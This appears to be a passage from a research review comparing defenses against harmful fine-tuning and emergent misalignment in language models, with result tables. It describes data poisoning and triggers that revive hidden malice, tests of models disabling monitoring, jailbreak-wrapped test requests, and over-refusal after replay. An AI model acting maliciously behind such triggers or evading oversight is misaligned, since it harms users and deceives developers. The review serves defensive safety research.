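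But the figure at 10% may be wrong. In all three tasks, the method's ASR with 10% poison is identical to its ASR with none, and so is its accuracy on GSM8K and SST2. The harmless GSM8K figure also appears as 2.7% in one place and 2.8% in another. The identical results are unlikely to be chance, and someone may have copied one set into the wrong table. If so, the method may already have been failing at 10%. In two other models trained on GSM8K, apparently at the same poison ratio, its ASR was higher than replay's, at 12.5% compared with 7.1% in Mistral and 11.1% compared with 4.0% in Gemma.

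### Why replay survives

A-GEM stops a training step from making safety worse, but it doesn't repair damage that has already happened. When 10% of the training examples are harmful and each batch has five examples, about 41% of batches contain at least one harmful one. A-GEM has to correct nearly all of those steps, using a safety gradient estimated from a few stored examples. Any errors build up, because a projected step leaves the safety loss unchanged.

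Replay includes refusals of harmful requests in the training data throughout fine-tuning. In dark experience replay, the correction also grows as the model's logits move away from the aligned model's, so it is strongest when the harmful examples have done the most damage. The harmful examples and the replayed refusals train the model toward opposite responses, and the outcome depends on which has more influence.

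When a developer simply mixes refusals into the data, that influence depends on numbers. Suppose that the data contain n_s refusals and n_h harmful answers, and that the model can't tell the two groups of requests apart. If p is its probability of refusing, the loss on these examples is

−n_s log p − n_h log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = n_s / (n_s + n_h). In the tests by Yi and colleagues, 100 safety examples faced 50 harmful ones at a 5% poison ratio and 250 at 25%. The formula gives refusal rates of 67% and 29%. The real models did better, probably because they started out aligned and training stopped well before this minimum, but they deteriorated in the same way:

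| Method | Harmful answers, 5% poison | Harmful answers, 25% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.9% | 53.8% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% |

The formula doesn't apply to dark experience replay, because its penalty is an average over the buffer and has its own weight, so 50 stored examples can count as much as 250. When *Unforgotten Safety* cut the buffer to 50 examples, the ASR on poisoned GSM8K rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%, even though harmful examples outnumbered stored ones by ten to one.

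SafeGrad also fits this explanation. It removes conflicts as A-GEM does, but it also adds its safety gradient at every step, which makes it partly a replay method. With ten safety examples and 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, 4.6% of the model's answers were harmful. When Yi and colleagues used supplied refusals instead of the aligned model's output probabilities, the figure was 31.5%, and they needed about 100 examples to get a comparable result. A full set of output probabilities evidently carries more information than one written refusal.

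Lisa's results are harder to explain. It kept the ASR at 7.1% with 30% poison in *Unforgotten Safety* but let it reach 44.5% with 25% poison in the study by Yi and colleagues. The studies used different models, and Yi and colleagues made ten passes through 1,000 examples, while *Unforgotten Safety* made three through 5,000. The buffer in *Unforgotten Safety* also came from the same data as the model's original safety training, which may have made that training easier to preserve. Comparing poison ratios can also mislead, because 10% meant 500 harmful examples in *Unforgotten Safety* and 100 in the other study. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, at least when the attacker ties them to a trigger phrase.

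### A different result for SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA looks far better in a more recent comparison. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on SST2 and raised the poison ratio from 5% to 50%. The share of harmful answers rose from 42.5% to 54.6% with ordinary training, from 39.5% to 48.9% with Lisa, and from 37.7% to 44.5% with SafeGrad. With SafeLoRA it stayed between 35% and 37%, close to the aligned model's 35.0%.

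Their GSM8K results suggest why. When half of the data was harmful, ordinary training raised the model's accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3%, but with SafeLoRA its accuracy was only 13.5%. The projection had removed the gains in mathematics along with the harmful behavior. This loss isn't visible on SST2 because the aligned model already classified 94.0% of the reviews correctly. The two studies probably applied SafeLoRA at different strengths. A strong setting undoes the fine-tuning, including the learned compliance that a weak setting leaves in place.

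The aligned model was also a poor standard for a defense to preserve in this study. Safety training with BeaverTails data raised the share of harmful answers from 43.4% to 54.6% in a larger Qwen model and from 55.3% to 78.6% in a Llama model.

### Refusing too much

Models trained with the replay methods also refused more harmless requests. *Unforgotten Safety* tested models trained with 10% poisoned data on three sets of harmless requests that look harmful. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model refused 18.0% of them with Lisa, 14.4% with dark experience replay, 3.0% with learning without forgetting and 1.3% with ordinary training. After fine-tuning on code, it refused 23.5% with Lisa and 16.1% with dark experience replay.

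The researchers attribute this to the extra safety data, which is plausible for Lisa because it trains directly on safety examples. But they don't report how often the model refused such requests before fine-tuning, so dark experience replay may only have preserved existing caution, as it did in the Llama model that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested.

### Good examples can hide bad ones

All of these experiments measured answers to harmful requests, so they could have missed a model that had learned malice. Dubiński and colleagues examined this case in April 2026 by mixing insecure code with ordinary chat in which GPT-4.1 had written helpful, harmless answers. Those answers serve the same purpose as a replay buffer, although they contain conversation rather than refusals.

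The model answered eight standard questions on topics like gender roles and making money quickly. It then answered them again with a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string. The prompt resembles the insecure training examples but contains no harmful request.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
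|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

One good example in the training data for every nine bad ones was enough to make GPT-4o look aligned on the standard questions. But when it had to answer in Python format, even four good examples for every bad one hardly reduced its misbehavior. Some misalignment remained when only 5% of the data was insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved the same way with both insecure code and bad security advice. After training on the advice, adding "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to a question brought out misaligned answers.

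The trigger can also be a subject rather than a format. In another experiment, the team generated 6,000 recipes and put a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves, into every dish with fish or seafood, leaving the other dishes safe. They then trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on a truthfulness test didn't fall. When the same questions mentioned the sea, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but only 1.4% for a question about guests for a seafood dinner party.

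These rates are much lower than those for code, and the separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. Still, a question about a fishing trip doesn't call for a harmful answer, so the model had apparently learned to act as a malicious assistant in conversations about fish.

### Training on good examples afterwards

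A developer who discovers the problem late could train the model on good examples after the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with models they had first trained only on insecure code. After 10,000 good chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python prompt, it still gave some on two of the eight questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

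The misbehavior survived in only 0.41% of answers, or about ten out of 2,400. Mixing the same kinds of data had left a rate of 22.3%, even with a higher proportion of good examples. One likely reason is that a mixed dataset keeps showing the model insecure code throughout training, which maintains the link between coding prompts and bad behavior. Once the bad examples stop, the model can forget what they taught. Forgetting helps the developer here, much as it did when Zhao and colleagues trained models on safe examples and the models forgot the unsafe ones.

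The forgetting is incomplete, however. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some triggered misbehavior remained after about 43,000 good examples. Using Alpaca instructions instead of the original chat prompts gave a similar result. Other prompts that resembled programming also revived the misbehavior, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

### Replay protects the contexts it covers

Good chat examples that never mention code can't teach a model to behave well when code comes up. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) describes this as a spurious correlation. In a mix of bad medical advice and safety examples, every prompt with a medical setting has a bad answer, and every safety example has a good answer and no medical setting. The model can therefore fit all of its data by behaving badly only in medical settings.

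Qwen2.5-7B was trained on bad advice about security, law or medicine, along with ordinary requests and good answers equal to 20% of the data. The standard questions were then asked with a single sentence about the user's situation in front of them. That sentence was about the same field as the bad advice but contained no request.

| Added data | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard questions | 36.0% | 37.7% | 34.4% |
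| Ordinary good examples, standard questions | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary good examples, with the sentence | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them used twice, with the sentence | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Copies with everyday settings, with the sentence | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with settings from the user's data, with the sentence | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating the good examples didn't help. The proposed defense, shown in the last row, attaches sentences from the user's own prompts to copies of the good examples. The developer doesn't need to know which data are harmful or what field they come from, and the total amount of training stays the same. Even attaching settings from everyday conversations removed most of the effect, so the defense mainly required training on good answers that followed some description of a situation.

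The copies didn't prevent the model from learning the bad advice. When Mai and Kaczér asked for advice in the same field, between 92.9% and 98.6% of answers were still misaligned. They regard this as success because a defense should not interfere with the user's task, and the method barely affected performance on harmless tasks. It is clearly not enough for a developer who wants safe medical answers. The defense keeps the harm from spreading beyond the task the model was trained on, but someone else must decide whether the model should learn that task at all. It also covers only triggers that occur in the user's prompts as descriptions of a situation, so an unusual answer format could still bring the behavior back.

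### Less harm, but harder to find

These defenses still make models less harmful overall, as Dubiński and colleagues accept. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of standard questions and about 65% of questions with coding cues. When 80% of the data was good, the rates were below 0.4% and 22.3%, although the coding cues differed somewhat. If 5% of a model's prompts resemble code, the mixture lowers the overall rate from about 22% to 1.5%. This improvement is worth keeping even though some misbehavior remains.

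But the improvement depends on what people use the model for. If 90% of prompts resemble code, the overall rate falls only from about 60% to 20%. Companies usually fine-tune a model for the work they will give it, so prompts that resemble the training data may be the most common. The standard tests would show a rate of only 0.4%, so a developer who would probably stop the release at 20% might not look further.

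Averaging can hide the same problem in the training objective. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that limiting the average damage to a set of safety examples doesn't limit the damage to each one. If the loss may rise by 0.5 on average, it can rise by 12 on 4% of the examples and stay the same on the rest. Their method aims to let fewer than 5% of the safety examples get noticeably worse. On GSM8K with half of the data harmful, it kept harmful answers at 36.0%, close to the aligned model's level. The Qwen model solved 26.7% of the problems, about twice as many as with SafeLoRA. But the method measures damage only on the examples in its safety set, so a set without coding prompts would miss the behavior that Dubiński and colleagues found.

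Adding good data doesn't always reduce the harm behind a trigger, either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at a task, all with an inoculation prompt. When they replaced 80% of these with clean examples under an ordinary prompt, misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt didn't change. They suggest that the contrast with the clean examples links the cheating to the inoculation prompt, whereas if every training prompt contains the inoculation, the cheating could go with either the task or the prompt.

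## Side-by-side tests on harmful and harmless data

Most defenses in the poisoning tests try to preserve the aligned model, so those tests can't show how they compare with steering or inoculation. Kaczér and colleagues tested both kinds of defense against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly bad advice about law, medicine or security. The model then answered 24 open-ended questions on other subjects, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

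### Bad legal advice

After training on the bad legal advice, 25.3% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after training on good legal advice. Both models had learned to answer legal questions, so the difference must come from what the first model learned from the bad answers. The legal data is therefore a fair test of whether a defense can handle a learned disposition.

The table shows results for the 7B model and a 32B model from the same family. The last column gives the share of bad answers to new legal questions. Both kinds of replay added harmless requests with good answers, equal to 5% of the training data. The tests on the 32B model did not include LDIFS or SafeLoRA.

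| Defense | General questions, 7B | General questions, 32B | Legal questions, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| LDIFS | 26.8% | – | – |
| SafeLoRA | 19.7% | – | – |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5% | 4.5% | 14.9% |
| Ordinary replay | 2.3% | 3.2% | 28.4% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| Preventative steering | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Selected replay | 0.8% | 4.0% | 27.2% |

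Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little. The tuning results give 3.0% instead of 2.2% for the same KL setting.

LDIFS is the clearest failure, but its failure is little evidence about whether preserving features can work. Kaczér and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, the largest 100 times the smallest, and none made a clear difference. The model also learned the bad legal advice as well as it did without the penalty, so the penalty was probably too weak to restrain either the intended learning or its side effects.

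The KL penalty, by contrast, suppressed the broad misalignment partly by keeping the model from learning its training data. At a penalty strength of λ = 0.03, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to 19.4% of the general questions and bad answers to 20.3% of the legal ones, close to the rates of 25.3% and 22.7% without a defense. The rates were 2.2% and 8.7% at λ = 0.1, and both were below 1% at λ = 0.3.

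The KL penalty worked better on insecure code. With λ = 0.03, it cut misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.5%, while the model still wrote insecure code about as often as without it. This benefit may not last, however. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a KL penalty also kept misalignment narrow, but a little further training without the penalty made it broad again.

SafeLoRA had a similar trade-off on the legal data. A stricter threshold lowered general misalignment from 19.7% to 3.5%, but also lowered bad legal answers from 9.6% to 1.1%. As in the poisoning tests, a strong projection mostly undid the fine-tuning.

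### How strongly to steer

Preventative steering looks far better than inoculation in the 7B model, although both supply a bad trait during training. Much of the gap may come from steering strength. Kaczér and colleagues chose the strongest setting they tried, α = 5. At α = 1, 9.5% of the general answers were still misaligned. Weak steering also made the model trained on insecure code incoherent in 55% of its answers, and an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned.

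For a fairer comparison, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, matched inoculation and steering by how much harmless learning each prevented. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters. A good defense should keep out the malice and let the model learn the capitals. They chose settings at which about half of the model's letters were capitals, compared with 99% after undefended training. At those settings, the model scored 31.5 out of 100 for malice with inoculation and 37.5 with steering, against 91.9 without a defense. Stronger versions of both methods stopped nearly all of the malice, but they also stopped the capitals.

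Neither method, then, was clearly better when their drawbacks were equal. Steering's advantage in the legal advice tests came with a similar drawback, since the 7B model gave bad answers to only 3.9% of new legal questions. A provider might welcome that if the advice is bad, but it suggests that strong steering would also interfere when a customer wants the model to learn something valuable from flawed answers.

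Inoculation also worked better in the larger model, where it removed almost nine tenths of the misalignment (32B), than in the smaller one, where it removed about a third (7B). A larger model may follow the instruction to be malicious more fully, so that the instruction accounts for more of each bad answer. Two sizes from one family are too few to confirm this explanation, but the difference shows that a ranking of defenses from a small model may not hold for a large one.

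### Replay chosen with the help of misaligned models

Selected replay starts from a large pool of harmless requests with good answers. To choose among them, the developer trains a few models on bad data and runs them, along with the aligned model, over every candidate. The score for a request x with answer y is the gap in prediction loss,

gap(x, y) = L_misaligned(x, y) − L_aligned(x, y),

where each L is the average of −log p over the tokens of the example. The developer keeps candidates with large gaps and removes refusals.

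Suppose one candidate is a soup recipe, with a loss of 0.9 in the aligned model and 1.0 in a misaligned one. The gap is only 0.1 because a malicious assistant would write much the same recipe. Another candidate is considerate advice about a quarrel with a friend, with losses of 1.0 and 1.8. The gap of 0.8 means that misalignment has made this answer much less likely, so training on the advice counteracts the bad character more than training on the recipe does.

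The examples serve the same purpose as in ordinary replay, but the selection method draws on the learned-compliance account. A provider has to train the misaligned models before seeing a customer's data, so the scores are useful only if models learn something in common from different bad datasets. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* cites earlier evidence for this, in which models trained on different bad datasets came to share one internal representation of misalignment. The scores would be a poor guide to what a model loses when it learns arithmetic, even if one reads the gap as a measure of what the misaligned models have forgotten, because those models forgot it while learning from bad answers.

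Kaczér and colleagues estimate that the selection takes 0.7 hours on one GPU for 10,000 candidates and a 7B model, compared with about 80 hours for 100 ordinary fine-tuning runs.

In the 7B model, selection lowered misalignment from 2.3% to 0.8% after the legal data and from 4.4% to 1.5% after the medical data, with smaller gains on the other two datasets. In the 32B model, selection made no consistent difference when replay added 5% to the data. At 20%, selected replay did better on all four datasets, though ordinary replay had already lowered misalignment to between 0.7% and 3.2%.

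Removing refusals was essential in the 32B model. When Kaczér and colleagues selected examples by the gap but left the refusals in, 13.8% of answers were misaligned after training on the legal data, a much higher rate than with random examples. Misaligned models probably assign refusals a low probability, which would give refusals large gaps and fill the buffer with them. Training on refusals teaches the model to turn down requests, but not to answer innocent questions decently. The examples that best protect against malice may therefore be ones with no obvious connection to safety.

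Another version dropped the misaligned models and had the aligned model write the replayed answers. This is closer to pure retention, since the examples contain only the model's own earlier behavior. After the 32B model was trained on the legal data with this method, 3.8% of its answers were misaligned, about the same as with selected replay, and 1.7% were incoherent, compared with 6.6% for selected replay. A developer can evidently suppress most of a learned disposition without a theory of what the data taught.

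The self-modeling study tested a more direct way to replay character by training GPT-4.1 on the statements of unpopular taste from the inoculation experiments, mixed with examples of the model answering questions about itself. It measured misalignment with the eight standard questions, a truthfulness test, and two scenarios that tempt the model to disable its monitoring or to frame a colleague. On average, the self-descriptions worked better than ordinary good examples or inoculation. Inoculation and the self-descriptions helped on mostly different measures, and using both worked best. However, the self-descriptions added up to 50% to the training data, compared with 5% for the replay in the main tests by Kaczér and colleagues.

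### The cost on harmless tasks

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers often can't tell which datasets are bad, so it would have to apply a defense to all of them. Kaczér and colleagues therefore also trained the 7B model on two harmless tasks. One was arithmetic with redefined symbols. In the first tier with changes, plus means times and times means plus, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Later tiers also redefine the other symbols. The table shows the share of correct answers.

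| Training | Normal symbols | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| No defense | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary replay, 5% | 36.2% | 29.4% | 36.7% | 37.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 40.1% | 28.6% | 34.8% | 32.0% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the new symbols. The aligned model assigns almost all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, and moving that probability to 8 incurs a large penalty. The penalty works the same way when the training data replace sound legal advice with bad advice.

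The other task was to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after training without a defense, and 44.6% after training with the KL penalty, so the penalty did no harm here. This task also required new knowledge, but the aligned model may not have strongly favored any answers that the penalty would preserve. If so, how much a KL penalty hinders learning depends less on how much a customer wants to teach the model than on how often the new answers contradict ones the model already strongly favored.

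Steering raised the Faroese score even more, from 40.7% to 48.9% at α = 5 in a separate set of five runs. Kaczér and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that the added vector may prevent overfitting.

Steering did much worse in reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with three billion parameters practiced on 1,000 GSM8K problems and then tried 100 new ones. These are averages over three runs:

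| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defense | 90.7% |
| Steering, α = 1 | 66.0% |
| Steering, α = 5 | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 61.3% |
| Ordinary replay, 5% | 91.3% |

Weak steering canceled the benefit of training, and strong steering left the model far worse at mathematics than before. Results with steering also varied widely between runs. The instruction to be evil didn't cause this damage, presumably because a small model told to be evil still solves the problem. The setting that worked best against bad legal advice therefore gave the worst results on this harmless task.

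### Supplying a trait that the data don't have

The one-trait example helps explain what steering and inoculation do to harmless data. If an outside source supplies the trait at strength s but the training answers contain none of it, the loss is

L(w) = ½k(w + s)²,

and training ends at w = −s. Instead of leaving the weights alone, the defense pushes them away from the trait. The aligned model needed no such correction, and the movement may affect other behavior.

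Grant and colleagues found that steering can push weights away from a trait. They trained an already malicious model on more malicious data. It ended 61 points less malicious with steering than without, while inoculation made a difference of less than one point. Inoculating with a single instruction worked somewhat better than with the sets of three used in that test, but still much less well than steering. Because all of this training used malicious data, the results don't show how strong steering's push would be on word problems.

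A developer who supplies the wrong trait gets little protection. When Grant and colleagues steered with a sycophancy vector while training on malicious data, the model still learned 95% of the malice it would have learned without steering, compared with 98% for a random vector. Some instructions to be sycophantic protected the model, but others hardly helped.

Inoculating harmless examples can also make a model learn less of a wanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026), most training answers showed a wanted trait together with an unwanted one, such as French written in capital letters or technical vocabulary in harmful financial advice. Only 5% were clean examples, which showed the wanted trait alone. Across six combinations of models and traits, with three runs each, inoculating every example taught the model less of the wanted trait than giving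 the clean examples an ordinary prompt. The clean examples seem to teach the model to write French even when nobody has asked for capitals.

Mistaking bad examples for clean ones left much more of the unwanted trait in the model, while inoculating clean examples by mistake barely affected suppression. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore inoculate it, and leave a small set of reliably clean ones uninoculated. Dymkiewicz and colleagues got their best results by repeating that clean 5% under many different prompts until it made up a quarter of the training run. This combined method also produced less emergent misalignment than ordinary inoculation in all three tests with harmful advice.

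### Six ways to train on harmless data

Kaczér and colleagues checked whether their defenses interfered with harmless tasks, but not whether the models were still safe afterwards. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues measured this in *Objective Matters* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity data, and repeated parts of the study on four other small models. They varied the training objective and kept the data and most settings the same.

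Besides ordinary training, inoculation and a KL penalty, they tested conditional training, which marks each prompt with a control token for safe or unsafe behavior. The other two objectives use pairs of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the better answer y⁺ to the worse answer y⁻. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a similar preference to the ordinary loss:

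L = −log p_θ(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ( log p_θ(y⁺ | x) − log p_θ(y⁻ | x) ).

Some of the worse answers were unsafe, so DPO and ORPO received safety information that ordinary training did not.

The researchers measured refusals by wrapping harmful requests in five simple jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play an unrestricted assistant. They also gave the models a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy and recorded how often the answers matched these traits. The table shows the average ASR over all amounts of training and how the traits changed after the longest training on mathematics.

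| Objective | ASR, mathematics | ASR, law | Bad traits, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.5% | 12.3% | largest rise |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 11.8% | clear rise |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | 12.0% | no significant rise |
| Conditional training | 9.5% | 12.3% | smaller rise |
| DPO | 9.1% | 12.3% | clear rise |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.9% | no significant rise |

The results for refusals are hard to interpret. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that ordinary training left models the most vulnerable as the amount of data grew, while inoculation and the KL penalty slowed the damage. But on mathematics, both methods had a higher average ASR than ordinary training, and the gap for the KL penalty is larger than the margins of error. On law, the six averages are too close to rank. The paper's formula for the KL objective also subtracts the penalty instead of adding it, which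 would reward movement away from the aligned model. This is probably a misprint, but it is another reason not to rely on the KL result for refusals.

ORPO had the lowest ASR on mathematics. After 800,000 tokens, its ASR was 8.7% and the model solved 60.0% of problems. With inoculation, the ASR was almost the same, at 9.3%, and the model solved 73.5%. ORPO's low ASR may be largely because the model learned to reject unsafe answers, which makes ORPO partly a form of safety training.

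The questionnaire results are clearer. Correct solutions to word problems contain no narcissism or malice, yet training on enough of them made the model's answers more narcissistic and malicious. Inoculation hardly reduced this change, but the KL penalty prevented it. The two explanations predict this result if the change was a side effect of learning mathematics, because the data contained no matching trait for inoculation to account for. However, questionnaire answers may not reflect how a model behaves elsewhere, and scores on most of the general tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias stayed stable.

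The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, a hundredth of the main setting in the study by Kaczér and colleagues. The one-weight formula, θ* = k / (k + λF), may explain why such a small penalty could be enough. Training on word problems pushes the model only weakly toward a worse character, so k is small and a small λ keeps the weight near its starting value. Bad legal advice pushes hard, and even λ = 0.01 barely reduced the misalignment it caused. But the two studies also used different models and learning rates, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the formula.

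Inoculation worked differently here from its intended use. Half of the training prompts asked for something bad, such as a logical fallacy, but the answers were ordinary correct solutions. If the instruction supplies s, and the weights can respond everywhere by w or only under the instruction by c, the loss is

L(w, c) = ½k(w + c + s)² + ½kw²,

which is smallest at w = 0 and c = −s. The model learns to ignore requests for bad behavior and otherwise stays as it was. That would help against jailbreaks, which also ask for bad behavior, but not against a change of character that appears without being requested. Vennemeyer and colleagues likewise suggest that inoculation acts only in contexts that resemble known failures.

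In a related result, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the bad answers paired with an inoculation prompt with clean ones, and the prompt then produced less of the bad behavior, roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Inoculation on purely harmless data may therefore work as a mild form of safety training.

### How far the sorting predicts the results

On harmful data, a developer could not have decided which defense to use from the explanation each one assumes. The KL penalty and replay are both meant to preserve earlier behavior, yet both were effective against a disposition that the model had clearly learned. LDIFS is also meant to preserve earlier behavior, but it failed. Inoculation, which suits a learned trait, did much worse than replay in the 7B model and about as well as replay in the 32B model.

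The self-modeling study offers one reason retention might work. When asked "Who are you?" 100 times, most misaligned models gave dozens of different answers and often named the wrong developer, which suggests that training had disrupted the aligned character more than it had installed a single new one. If so, emergent misalignment includes a loss that retention can prevent. But GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still described itself normally under ordinary prompts, and disruption alone wouldn't explain why bad legal advice caused so much more misalignment than good legal advice.

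Sorting the defenses this way is more useful for predicting their side effects. A KL penalty relies on the aligned model's answers being right, and it kept the model from learning the arithmetic task, where those answers were wrong. Steering relies on the data containing the trait it supplies, and it ruined reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the data did not contain it. Replay relies least on either assumption, and 5% replay did little harm to any of the harmless tasks. Its main side effect in these tests was less coherent answers. After training on the legal data, a third of the 7B model's general answers were incoherent with 20% ordinary replay, compared with 23% without replay.

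The misalignment rates measured after replay may also be too low. Kaczér and colleagues asked their general questions without cues from the training data, and later work found that such cues can bring the misbehavior back after replay or inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues did not test the KL penalty or steering with such cues. The cues might bring back less misbehavior with those two methods, because they also reduced the bad behavior in its original setting. On new legal questions, the 32B model gave bad answers 7.7% of the time with the KL penalty and 0.9% with steering, compared with 27.2% with selected replay.
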